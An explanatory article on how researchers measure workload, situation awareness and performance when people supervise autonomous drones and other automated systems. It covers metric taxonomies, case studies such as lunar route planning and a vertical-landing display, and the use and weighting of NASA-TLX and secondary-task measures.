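# Measuring Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems: Choosing Metrics for Workload, Situation Awareness and Performance

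## What does a human supervisor do, and what are workload, situation awareness and performance?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a system that largely operates itself, monitors it and steps in when something needs to change. Pilots do this when they manage an autopilot, as do the operators of power stations, chemical plants and unmanned aircraft. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have spent about four decades trying to measure how well such arrangements perform. In much of that research, one person supervises several drones or ground robots, and the researchers repeatedly measure workload (how heavily the job loads the operator), situation awareness (how well the operator understands what is going on) and performance (what the operator and machines achieve together).

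### Two control loops

The term "supervisory control" is based on a comparison with managing staff. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe a supervisor who gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff. In Sheridan's 1992 wording, which Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) adopt in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that itself closes a control loop with the world.

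Closing a control loop means acting, sensing the effect and correcting the next action. A drone flying to a point on the map does this without help. Many times a second, its computer reads position and heading from the sensors, compares them with the planned route and adjusts the motors. If a crosswind pushes the drone sideways, the next reading shows the drift and the next command corrects it. The operator runs a slower loop around this one: they check the drone's position and the mission's progress on a display, compare them with what the mission requires, and send a new destination or take over the controls.

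Pina and colleagues build their model of supervisory control on these two loops. They call the computer, sensors and actuators together an autonomous platform, because not every supervised system is a vehicle. The operator sees the mission only indirectly, and the model includes the uncertainty this adds. Sensors are inaccurate, actuators lag, and a flat display loses some of a three-dimensional world.

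Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense of the term. It covers a computer that merely combines data into a readable display, or expands a short command into detailed control actions, with no immediate feedback on the result. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of system they are using, because in both cases they see the process only through the computer.

### One operator and four drones

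For example, an operator at a desk might supervise four drones using a map and a video window. She clicks on a target area and a drone flies there by itself. When it arrives, she searches its camera image for a target, such as a white van in a car park, and either marks the van or reports that it is not there. Sometimes a circle appears on the map around a threat, and any drone whose route crosses the circle needs a new route. This example resembles the task in RESCHU, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulation that Pina and colleagues describe. In RESCHU, people navigate unmanned vehicles, operate their cameras and identify targets.

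Her work follows Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle for all supervisors: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. The steps repeat at different speeds. Small corrections, such as nudging a waypoint, are part of monitoring and take seconds. After an intervention, such as pulling a drone off its task because of a threat, she returns to giving instructions. What she learns about the drones, perhaps that they cross the map more slowly than she assumed, changes her plans only after a while or on the next mission. Her work is mostly thinking, with very little steering, and it comes in bursts.

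A planning program could assign the targets faster than she can. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues still see a use for people in such systems, because automated planners can be brittle when something unexpected happens, and a person can apply reasoning and experience.

One person can supervise several drones only because each runs alone for a while, so her attention becomes the scarce resource. Pina and colleagues describe the routine: she watches the whole group, chooses a platform, deals with it, then returns to the group view or moves straight to another platform. Suppose a drone has just arrived over a car park, and she is searching its video for a van. While she searches, she cannot study the map carefully. A threat circle appears across the route of a drone bound for the harbour, and another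 drone has finished its job and is circling. She may miss the threat, or see it but stay with the video a little too long because she has nearly found the van. The idle drone may be waiting because she is busy or because she has forgotten it. These two faults need different remedies, but an observer sees a circling drone in both cases, and Pina and colleagues warn that the two kinds of delay are hard to separate in data.

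Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, recorded mistakes of this sort in a simulated search and rescue mission. Participants sent vehicles into a maze to fetch objects and had to get every vehicle out before time ran out. Their score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost. They did not have to use every vehicle, but when eight were available, the average participant sent more than six into the maze in the first minute, which was more than people could manage on average. Near the end they again sent in too many, noticed in the last minute and hurriedly rerouted vehicles, often too late to save them. A visual alert showed which vehicles needed a new task or help with an object, and when the mission was about to end, but it did not rank these by priority, so participants had to decide the order themselves.

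Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings point out in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling* that operators of many drones can also be overwhelmed by what the cameras collect, and then struggle to find the part that matters. An operator who distrusts the automation may lose time by repeatedly checking its low-level functions. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that her behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to her, whatever its real reliability. The job is harder still when the drones depend on one another. If two of them must film the same van from opposite sides, rerouting one means retiming the other, so she has to work out how each change affects both.

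### Four stages of information processing

Rerouting the harbour drone involves several stages, and automation can take over some of them and leave the rest to the operator. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. For the drone, acquisition software might turn a camera towards anything that moves, and analysis software might work out which routes will cross a threat circle. At the decision stage, a program could propose a detour or choose one itself, and at the action stage the autopilot flies it. The operator in the scene has only the autopilot, so she handles the other three stages herself.

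Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Once a program proposes detours, the operator judges routes instead of working them out herself. This may take less effort, but it may also leave her less aware of where the threats are, which matters when the program proposes a bad route.

Four stages can be too many to measure separately in people. Pina and colleagues merge acquisition and analysis into a single step, problem recognition, because experimenters often cannot tell where gathering information ends and making sense of it begins. Recognition and decision can also be hard to separate, because under time pressure, recognising a familiar situation tends to bring the likely response to mind. When the steps cannot be separated, Pina and colleagues suggest measuring the whole task, for example by timing how long an operator takes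 to detect and correct a drone's deviation from its route.

### Mental workload

Mental workload is the demand that a task places on a person relative to that person's limited mental resources. Task load is the demand alone, such as four drones, an image every thirty seconds and two threats a minute. Two operators with the same task load can have quite different workloads. Someone who has studied aerial images for years may find the van at a glance, while a beginner searches row by row. Strategy also affects workload. An operator who leaves two drones circling while she deals with an image reduces her workload for the moment but uses up drone time. Workload is therefore, as Pina and colleagues write, specific to the person as well as the task, and counting drones or alarms cannot measure it.

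People have several kinds of mental resources. Seeing and hearing draw on partly separate ones, so a radio call during an image search may add less to the operator's workload than a second image would.

As long as a task demands less than an operator's full capacity, the operator can absorb extra work with no visible loss of performance. This is a large part of the reason for measuring workload. Workload measures can reveal a bottleneck where performance might have broken down but did not in that experiment, and they can distinguish between two designs that produce equally good results but require very different amounts of effort from their users.

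### Situation awareness

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's current knowledge of a changing situation. The standard definition, from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. When the threat circle appears, perception is noticing the circle and the harbour drone's position. Comprehension is realising that the circle lies across that drone's route. Projection is seeing that the drone will enter the circle in about forty seconds, before the search for the van is likely to end.

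An operator can fail at any of these levels, and each failure needs a different remedy. If she never noticed the circle, a brighter symbol might help. If she noticed it but didn't connect it to the route, the display could highlight the crossing point. If she made the connection but thought she had plenty of time, she needed a countdown. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of the environment a person can take in and interpret. Both limits affect the drone operator, who can look at only one window at a time and must remember what the others showed.

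SA is different from knowing how drones behave in general, which researchers call a mental model. A mental model stays fairly stable from one mission to the next, while SA can become outdated within half a minute. Projection draws on both, since predicting where a drone will be requires some idea of how it flies. Pina and colleagues suggest that better prediction distinguishes expert operators from intermediate ones. They also count the operator's certainty as part of SA, so correctly guessing where a drone is does not equal knowing it. They cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant as an example of what poor SA can lead to.

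Pina and colleagues class both workload and situation awareness as precursors of behaviour, meaning states that exist before the operator does anything an observer could record.

### Performance at three points

The word performance is ambiguous unless one specifies whether it refers to the platform, the operator or the mission. Platform performance is how well the drone does its own part, including whether it holds its route in wind, how accurate its sensors are and how long it can work before it needs a person. Operator performance is how well the operator decides and acts, including how soon she reacts to a threat, how many images she judges correctly and whether she turns to the most urgent drone first. Mission effectiveness is how well the human and the platforms together achieve the mission's goals. For the four drones, it might be measured by the number of targets correctly identified,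 perhaps with a deduction for each drone lost.

Good results at one of these points do not guarantee good results at another. *A metric taxonomy for supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* states that good vehicle performance does not imply good operator performance, or vice versa. For example, a drone can fly a flawless route to the wrong car park, and an operator can judge every image correctly but still find few vans because the drones deliver the images slowly.

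### From construct to measure

An experimenter can count vans and time a drone's flight, but nobody can observe workload or SA directly. They are constructs, quantities that researchers infer from things they can observe. The researcher first chooses a metric, an aspect of the construct that should vary with it. For workload, this could be spare capacity, which shrinks as the load grows. The researcher then chooses a measure, a way of turning the metric into a number. For example, the researcher could send messages to a chat window on the operator's screen during the mission and time her replies. The operator knows that the drones take priority over the chat, so her response time indicates how much capacity the drones leave free.

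Authors use these terms differently. Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, treat metrics as constructs, so SA is a metric, a subjective response is a measure of it, and a questionnaire at the end of the experiment is the measuring technique. A number is useful only to the extent that it reflects the construct, and it may not reflect it well. For example, an operator may take twenty seconds to answer a chat message because she was absorbed in the camera image, because she types slowly, or because she overlooked the message.

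The planned RESCHU experiments had the same difficulty with SA. The researchers chose the time an operator takes to respond to a threat area as a sign of her awareness. Pina and colleagues caution that this response time covers one narrow part of SA and also varies with workload, skill and strategy. An operator who sees the threat area at once and correctly judges that she has time to finish with the van first will get the same slow score as one who has not seen it.

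## Why is a mission score not enough?

Different causes can produce the same mission score, just as they can produce the same response time to a threat. Suppose the operator with four drones identifies nine vans in half an hour, and the designer had hoped for fifteen. The drones may have flown too slowly, the operator may have misjudged images, or two drones may have circled for ten minutes because she forgot them. Each fault needs a different fix, such as a faster drone, a sharper camera or a better alert, and the designer cannot tell from the score which to choose. Pina and colleagues start from this problem. They write that mission effectiveness is the most popular way to evaluate teams of people and automation, but that it is often not enough to explain what went wrong or to find improvements.

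A second measure can sometimes suggest how to improve a system when the mission score does not. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) ran a maze mission with the scoring rule described earlier, objects collected minus robots lost. Twelve people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, a participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for recognising a target in video. Participants who took longer to find cities tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.72. This suggested redesigning the system to help people recognise targets. However, the sample was small, and the study did not test whether such help would raise scores.

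The score in that experiment also combined two opposing trends. Teams of six and eight robots collected more objects than smaller teams but also lost more robots. An operator who collects nine objects and loses three robots gets the same six points as one who collects six objects and loses none. Yet the first operator probably needs fewer robots, and the second might be able to manage more.

Researchers still need the mission score to judge how much the other measurements matter. If a new display raises workload slightly but the operator finds twice as many vans, few people would reject it.

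### Habit and measuring everything

Researchers who want to measure more than a mission score have had little guidance on which metrics to add. According to Pina and colleagues, they commonly either reuse the metrics from their previous studies or record every system parameter to avoid missing anything.

Choosing metrics by habit fails when the research question changes. A laboratory that always measures reaction time will keep measuring it, even if its latest display mainly changes where operators look. Measuring everything would avoid this problem, but it takes time and money, and some measurements disrupt the task, as when an operator has to stop to answer questions.

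Using many metrics also creates a statistical problem. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive in each test. If they compare two identical displays on twenty independent metrics, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Correlated metrics raise this risk less steeply, but they can lead researchers to count the same effect twice. Reaction times to different events often rise and fall together, so Pina and colleagues advise against reporting them as separate findings.

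### Two earlier frameworks

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed six linked metrics built around the attention that a robot demands. One is task effectiveness. They accept that people ultimately care about it but argue that it offers no insight into how to improve an interface. The other five measure how long a robot works acceptably without attention, how much effort it takes to instruct, what share of the operator's time it takes up, how much time that leaves free, and how many robots one person can run.

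These metrics need to be read together because improving one can harm the team. A slower robot can run unattended for longer because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes more time to reach its target. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but the operator could spend so much effort writing the instructions that the gain disappears. Olsen and Goodrich also warn about scores taken partway through a task, because a robot may be closing rapidly on its target while driving into a dead end.

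This framework represents the operator mostly as a supply of attention. Olsen and Goodrich admit that they cannot tell whether an operator is daydreaming or concentrating on a robot, so they estimate effort indirectly. Pina and colleagues object that the operator's mental limits are often the main bottleneck, so a framework should measure those too.

Three years later, *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, covered the human, the robot and the system. For the operator, they recommend measuring situation awareness, workload and the accuracy of mental models. For the robot, they list autonomy and awareness of people and of its own limits. System metrics include how much of the mission the team completes in the way its designers intended. If a robot meant to be fully autonomous needs a person to step in 20 per cent of the time, they count it as 80 per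 cent effective, even if it finishes every task.

Steinfeld and colleagues make the same criticism of overall scores. Robot competitions in the search-and-rescue arena typically scored teams by the number of victims found minus penalties. A team with a capable robot could therefore tie with a team whose skilled operator made up for a poor robot.

Pina and colleagues call this framework an important effort but criticize it for having no metrics for collaboration among humans or among robots, and for not treating trust as a common metric. The second criticism is only partly fair, since Steinfeld and colleagues do list trust, but under social tasks such as guiding visitors or helping patients. Trust also matters in other tasks, as when a drone operator keeps checking a reliable autopilot.

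### Five metric classes

Pina and colleagues keep the human, robot and system measures and add a class for collaboration. They assume that individual metrics are specific to a mission, but that metric classes, which group the metrics for one aspect or component of a system, apply across missions. For example, a count of vans is irrelevant to a power station, but the same metric classes can apply because a power station also has goals, automation and an operator with limited attention.

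The count of vans is a mission effectiveness metric. Depending on the goal, other metrics in this class may measure time, the number of errors or the share of a larger task that the team completes.

The other classes follow from the model with two control loops. The automation's own loop gives the class of platform behaviour. For the four drones, an engineer could record the share of the mission each drone spends carrying out instructions and the share it spends waiting for them. This class also includes reliability, ease of use and the platform's ability to detect its own faults.

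The human behaviour class of metrics comes from the operator's slower loop and has two parts. Attention allocation is how she divides her time among tasks, for example the percentage of time she spends on the most urgent one. Information processing is how well she handles each task, for example the proportion of images she judges correctly. She may judge every image correctly and still let a drone fly into a threat circle because she was working on an image she should have left for later. Attention allocation is harder to score because scoring it requires knowing the best allocation. Pina and colleagues suggest approximating the best allocation mathematically where possible and otherwise comparing the operator with an expert or with the best performer in the study.

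Behaviour alone does not show why she left the drone too late, so the next class of metrics covers the precursors of behaviour. These include workload, situation awareness, self-confidence, emotional state and physical conditions such as fatigue and discomfort. A workload rating after the mission is a simple example of such a metric.

The remaining class is collaboration. Between one operator and her platforms, it covers her mental model of the automation, her trust in it, and how well it can recognise her commands and intentions. An operator ignores good routes if she trusts a route planner too little, and fails to step in when it breaks down if she trusts it too much. A researcher might ask her to rate her trust and compare the ratings with the planner's reliability. With several operators, the class also covers how they share knowledge. One measure is the percentage of necessary facts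 that two people know, only one knows, or nobody knows. Drones that coordinate among themselves need a similar measure, such as how fast they react together to an event without the operator's help.

As a rule of thumb, Pina and colleagues propose using at least one metric from each of the five classes. They consider using one from every subdivision inefficient and costly.

### A route across the Moon

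One of their case studies shows what a measure of situation awareness can add to a good mission score. In *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, Marquez and Cummings (2008) tested software for planning an astronaut's walk. They used terrain from around Cone Crater on the Moon, where the Apollo 14 crew, navigating with a paper map, lost track of their position and gave up on reaching the rim.

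The 27 participants, mostly graduate students, had to find the route between two points that minimised a cost function, while passing through a marked area and avoiding obstacles. The function depended on lighting, because terrain on the Moon is hard to read when the sun is at a bad angle. Few people have any practice minimising such functions. The simpler one was cos(2φ) + 2, where φ is the sun's elevation angle minus the slope angle of the ground. The harder one multiplied this by cos(2θ) + 2, where θ is the angle between the sun's compass direction and the direction of travel.

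Participants planned routes with two levels of automation. At the lower level, they placed every point themselves, and the computer calculated the route's cost. At the higher level, they chose one point in the marked area, and the computer found the lowest-cost path from the start through that point to the goal. After each trial, they answered two multiple-choice questions, one about what the display had shown, such as the sun's position, and one about how a change would affect the cost.

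| Average result | Lower automation | Higher automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above the computer's best route, simpler function | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| Cost above the computer's best route, harder function | 15.5% | 0.25% |
| Time per route | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Awareness questions correct, out of 4 | 3.19 | 2.33 |

The higher level of automation is clearly better if judged only on cost and time. But 81 per cent of participants answered at least three of the four awareness questions correctly with the lower level, compared with 41 per cent with the higher. With less automation, participants spent 42 to 50 per cent of their time adjusting a route and watching how the cost changed, whereas with more automation they mostly discarded a route and asked for another. Marquez and Cummings suggest that people learned how the problem worked by adjusting routes and spending more time on the task.

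The route costs were near-perfect partly because the computer drew most of each route and also supplied the standard of comparison. Every participant used the lower level of automation first, because a pilot study had suggested that starting with the higher level would influence how people planned by hand. Fatigue or boredom could therefore explain some of the drop in correct answers to the awareness questions, and practice could explain some of the gain in speed. The automation never failed, so the experiment could not show whether people with poorer awareness would have missed a bad route.

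A second experiment came closer to that question, though it used only the lower level of automation. Pina and colleagues report that participants planned some routes after being told that the computer's cost figures were inaccurate. With accurate figures, the best performers were mostly people with an ordinary elevation map. With inaccurate figures, people whose map coloured the terrain by total cost did better. The type of map had no overall effect on performance, so this is only a tendency. Still, a designer who scored only the normal trials might have chosen the map that helped less when the figures were wrong.

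This experiment also showed that a measure of behaviour can miss some of the strategies people use. The researchers recorded the share of time that participants spent modifying a route, which captured the strategy of 26 of them. The other eight explored the problem by drawing several separate routes, a strategy the measure did not capture.

### A display for vertical landing

*An Ecological Perceptual Aid for Precision Vertical Landings* (Smith, 2006) studied a cockpit instrument that combined altitude and vertical speed in one picture. The pilot controls the aircraft by hand, so the task is not supervisory control. Pina and colleagues include the study in their review because it addressed the same question of whether a new display helps and which measures would show it.

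Participants with experience of helicopters or PC flight simulators flew a simulated Harrier, a jet that can land vertically. One group had the new instrument and the other had conventional readouts. They hovered at a set altitude and then descended at a prescribed speed. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they held the hover altitude, how steadily they hovered or how long they took to descend. Pina and colleagues list the fourth performance measure, vertical speed precision, as "significantly lower" with the new instrument. Since the underlying measure was an error, this may mean that pilots held their speed better, but the wording is ambiguous.

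Participants also rated their workload from 1 to 10. With the new instrument, the ratings were marginally lower for the whole group and significantly lower for experts. This matters because hovering and descending to land are the phases of vertical flight with the highest workload, as Smith and Cummings (2009) note in *Improving Precision Vertical Flight Operations through a Direct-Perception-Action Display*. An instrument that makes these phases easier might leave a pilot better able to cope with a gust or a radio call.

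Pina and colleagues call the workload metric essential to this study, but the evidence for that is weaker than in the lunar study. Much of it comes from a subgroup, and one of their extra analyses selected the best performers, when the instrument itself might have affected who performed best. The performance measures may also have been too imprecise. Each participant announced when a 20-second hover had begun, and the researchers later concluded that this period did not necessarily include the participant's best hovering.

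### Reading the measures together

Both studies depended on a comparison between classes. Pina and colleagues give a more puzzling example, in which workload is high, attention seems badly divided and situation awareness is low, yet the mission succeeds. They suggest that the system may be robust enough to succeed despite the operator's difficulties, but they think it more likely that one of the measures is faulty or that the researchers failed to measure something important.

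The lunar study is a reason to take robustness more seriously than they do. Its participants produced excellent routes while knowing less about the problem, and nothing suggests that either measurement was badly wrong. As long as capable automation works, good results may not depend on how well the operator understands the problem. The table lists this pattern and three others, with checks that could help distinguish the explanations.

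| Pattern | Possible explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| High workload, low awareness, successful mission | The system tolerates the operator's lapses, or a measure is faulty or missing | Make the mission harder, and measure awareness in a second way |
| Equal mission results, lower workload with one design | That design leaves more spare capacity, or the mission measure is too coarse | Add tasks until performance falls |
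| Better mission results but lower awareness with more automation | The automation produces the result while the operator loses track | Make the automation fail and see who notices |
| Moderate workload, good awareness, poor mission results | The platforms limit the team, or the operator distrusts or misunderstands them | Measure platform delays and errors, then trust |

### Does every class need a metric?

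Pina and colleagues also used their five classes to audit their own laboratory. They examined the lunar and landing studies, a study of audio alarms for drone operators, and the planned RESCHU experiments. They had measured mission effectiveness and human behaviour fairly consistently, mainly through reaction times and the accuracy of decisions. None of the experiments had a metric for platform behaviour or collaboration, and only RESCHU had one for attention allocation, which was the time that vehicles wait for the operator. Elsewhere they had collected several correlated metrics that added little. They concluded that they had tended to pick popular measures that were easy to gather, without a clear idea of what each measured. They believe that other researchers do the same, but the audit covers only a few experiments from one laboratory.

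The alarm study shows both the gaps and the redundancy. Participants supervised one drone or four while different sounds warned them that a drone had left its course or would arrive late. Nobody missed a late arrival, and the number of missed course deviations did not differ between alarms, so the mission metrics did not distinguish the alarms. However, people reacted fastest to continuous sounds that changed with the drone's state. The researchers also measured workload twice, by counting missed radio calls and with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six rating scales. Neither measure showed a difference, and Pina and colleagues infer that the second was unnecessary.

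That inference is too strong. The researchers had deliberately given the conditions similar workloads, so any two reasonable measures should have agreed. Measures that agree under those conditions may still disagree when workloads differ.

The case for one metric per class rests mostly on logic. If nobody measures a part of the system, a fault there can go unnoticed until it causes trouble. The experiments cannot confirm the rule, because none of them followed it. After their audit, Pina and colleagues suggest more modestly that mission effectiveness, human behaviour and its precursors seem to be the minimum to measure. They leave open whether the other two classes are worth measuring until someone weighs the benefits against the costs.

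Applying the rule mechanically would sometimes waste effort. The alarms in the audio study never gave false warnings, so measuring trust in them would have revealed little. The landing display had no automation whose independence anyone could assess. A metric can also nominally cover a class without adding separate information. In the second lunar experiment, the researchers used performance with inaccurate cost figures as their measure of situation awareness, so they could not use awareness to explain that performance.

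The five classes are therefore more useful as a list of things to consider than as a set of required measurements. If an experiment compares two map displays and the drones fly identically with both, a detailed study of the autopilot will add little. If one of the displays also proposes detours around threats, the operator's trust in those detours could determine the result, so the researcher should measure it.

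## How is workload measured, and what does each measure miss?

The pilots in the landing study rated their workload from 1 to 10. Asking people is the easiest way to measure workload, but researchers can also give the operator a second, less important task and see how well she does it, or record signals from her body, such as her heartbeat and the size of her pupils. These three methods often produce different workload estimates for the same mission.

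### How NASA-TLX works

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from 1986. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland define workload as the burden on an operator of reaching a particular level of performance. People mean different things by the word, so one person may rate how difficult the task was while another rates how hard they tried, and nobody can tell which from the number. To address this, Hart and Staveland collected ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations, and settled on six scales.

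The scales are mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. The operator marks each one on a line from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The first five scales run from low (0) to high (100), and performance runs from good (0) to poor (100), so a higher number adds to workload on every scale.

The original version also has a weighting step. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the operator chooses the scale that contributes more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times she chooses it, from 0 to 5. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15. The operator with four drones might produce these numbers:

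| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 970 |

Her weighted score is 970/15, or 64.7. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings. This version, called raw TLX, gives her a score of 290/6, or 48.3.

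The scores differ by 16 points because her highest ratings fall on the scales she considers most important, not because either score is wrong. With these ratings, no other answers to the 15 comparisons could produce a higher weighted score, and reversing the order of the weights would produce a 32. Physical demand accounts for nearly half the gap. She rates it 10 because she sits at a desk, and raw TLX gives that rating a sixth of the total weight. Without it, the raw score would be 56. A designer who compared a raw 48 from one laboratory with a weighted 65 from another might conclude that the second system was harder to use, even if the operators had given identical ratings.

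### Weighted or raw?

The weights were supposed to remove differences in how people define workload, but the method of choosing them limits which weights people can give. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues point out in *Weight watchers* (2021) that anyone who answers the 15 comparisons consistently must end up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale then always gets a third of the total weight, and the bottom one has no effect on the score. An operator who thinks that mental demand and time pressure matter equally can give them equal weights only if her answers to the comparisons are inconsistent.

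Virtanen and colleagues suggest other methods, including Swing. The operator gives 100 points to the most important scale and any others she considers equally important, then 0 to 99 to the rest. Suppose she gives 100 points each to mental and temporal demand, 80 to effort, 60 to performance, 40 to frustration and 20 to physical demand. With the ratings in the table, her score would be 59.

No weighting method is clearly worth the effort. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the raw and weighted versions. The raw version was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026), twenty fighter pilots flew 716 simulator missions and set their weights by the Swing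 method. The average score was 47.0 with weights and 43.2 without, a much smaller gap than in the drone example. The simple average of the five scales other than physical demand ranked the missions in almost the same order as the full weighted score (rank correlation 0.97). Some of that agreement is inevitable because both scores include the same five ratings, but it suggests that weights seldom change which missions look hardest.

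Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) say in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* that raw TLX is now the recommended version. Of the 75 papers they sampled from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, 14 stated that they used raw TLX and two stated that they used the weighted version. Most of the others did not give enough detail to tell. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) also note in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* that data visualization researchers often leave out the weighting.

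Virtanen and colleagues object that raw TLX is justified only when the six scales matter about equally, which is hardly true of desk work. This objection matters little for most comparisons between two displays, because the low physical rating reduces both scores by a similar amount. It matters more when a study compares desk work with physical work, or when someone interprets a single score by itself.

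### What ratings miss

Operators usually fill in NASA-TLX after the mission, so its six ratings have to summarize the whole mission. Hart and Staveland accept that people can report only what they remember, and that each moment's experience replaces the last. Suppose a half-hour mission has 28 quiet minutes and two frantic ones, when three threats appear together. The operator's workload will look low if she rates the average and high if she rates the peak, and Donmez and colleagues warn that people differ in which they report. The designer may need to know about the peak, because a drone is most likely to fly into a threat then, but an end-of-mission score cannot show when it occurred.

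The scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 80 does not represent a third more workload than a score of 60, because equal steps on the scale do not correspond to equal steps in workload. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another that found two groups of people who scored 12 and 15 after doing nothing but wait. Hart thought researchers were still a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high whatever the task, but she suggested that pooling the hundreds of existing studies might help find one.

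The way the scales are presented also affects scores. Some people misread the performance scale because it runs the opposite way from what they expect. An operator who marks 90 instead of 10 to report near-perfect performance adds 13 points to her raw score. Babaei and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people gave the same task higher ratings on a computer than on paper.

Workload ratings work best when the same person rates both conditions. Babaei and colleagues had 100 people do either an easy or a hard version of an unfamiliar text-entry task online, then complete NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire about specific mental resources, such as short-term memory. The results gave little evidence that the two questionnaires agreed with each other or were sensitive to difficulty. But each person did only one version, so differences in how people use the scales could have hidden a real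 effect.

Shorter, more frequent ratings would reduce reliance on memory. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of drone swarms. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just shrunk slightly, they tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when its size had stayed the same. When it had just grown slightly, their ratings tended to be the same or lower. These differences faded with larger changes in size.

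Hunt and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to workload left over from the larger swarm. The rating process could also produce this pattern. Someone who starts from their previous answer and adjusts it too little will rate workload too high when the swarm is shrinking and too low when it is growing. Small changes in swarm size had little effect on how accurately people named the colour, so accuracy cannot show which explanation is right.

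### Why one questionnaire dominates

Alternatives to NASA-TLX exist, but few people use them. Babaei and colleagues found 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, and only two used anything else, one of them a version of NASA-TLX for drivers.

In 2014 Joost de Winter argued that the questionnaire owes its popularity to a "Matthew effect", in which popular things become more popular because they are already popular. As Babaei and colleagues summarize the argument, NASA's name gave the questionnaire a wide audience, and it became the obvious choice even though it may not be the most reliable. Its persistent faults support this view. The performance scale still confuses people, and NASA's website has carried two inconsistent versions. But the questionnaire could also be popular because it is useful. According to Hart's review, researchers had found over two decades that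 it was easy to use and reliably sensitive to differences between tasks.

The best argument for keeping a dominant questionnaire is that it lets researchers compare studies, but they lose much of that advantage by using it inconsistently. In the CHI sample, Babaei and colleagues found versions with 7, 10, 11 and 20 points per scale, and 20 papers that compared individual scales without calculating an overall score.

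De Winter also argued that the measuring procedure defines what "workload" means, rather than capturing a quantity inside the operator. In his view, a measure's worth depends on whether its result predicts something useful. In their reply, *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, de Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014) largely accept this but object to letting one questionnaire define workload. They note that people can make an extra effort to protect their performance without being fully aware of it, and that in some cultures people may not like to admit that they had to try hard. They recommend also measuring performance and, if possible, physiology.

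### Secondary tasks

A secondary task measures how much spare capacity the main task leaves. Suppose the operator hears a beep every few seconds and presses a button as fast as she can without neglecting the drones. She takes 0.4 seconds when all four drones are parked, and 0.9 seconds when she is searching a car park with one drone while two others approach threats. The extra half-second suggests that the drones have taken up much of her spare capacity, even if she makes no mistakes with them. The method's main advantage over the mission score is that it can detect this increase in workload while the operator still has capacity to spare, when the score tends not to change.

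Response time has a true zero (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019, *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*), so 0.9 seconds is more than twice 0.4. This doesn't mean the operator's workload has more than doubled, because nobody knows how many milliseconds correspond to a unit of workload.

The secondary-task method assumes that the operator puts the drones first. If she finds the beeps annoying and answers them at once, her response times stay short but she supervises the drones less well. Matthews and colleagues note that it is hard to control how people divide their effort, especially in complex tasks. The beeps also add to the workload they are meant to measure. Running some missions without them is a sensible check. If the operator then finds more vans or loses fewer drones, the secondary task was interfering with the main one.

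A secondary task, such as responding to a beep, can test the wrong capacity. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate mental resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking. An operator whose visual attention is fully occupied by a camera image might still respond quickly to a beep, so her response times would overstate her spare visual capacity. A secondary task detects load better when it draws on the same resources as the main task, but it also interferes more with that task. Spotting a small symbol on the screen, for example, would test the operator's visual capacity better than a beep would, but it would take her eyes off the image.

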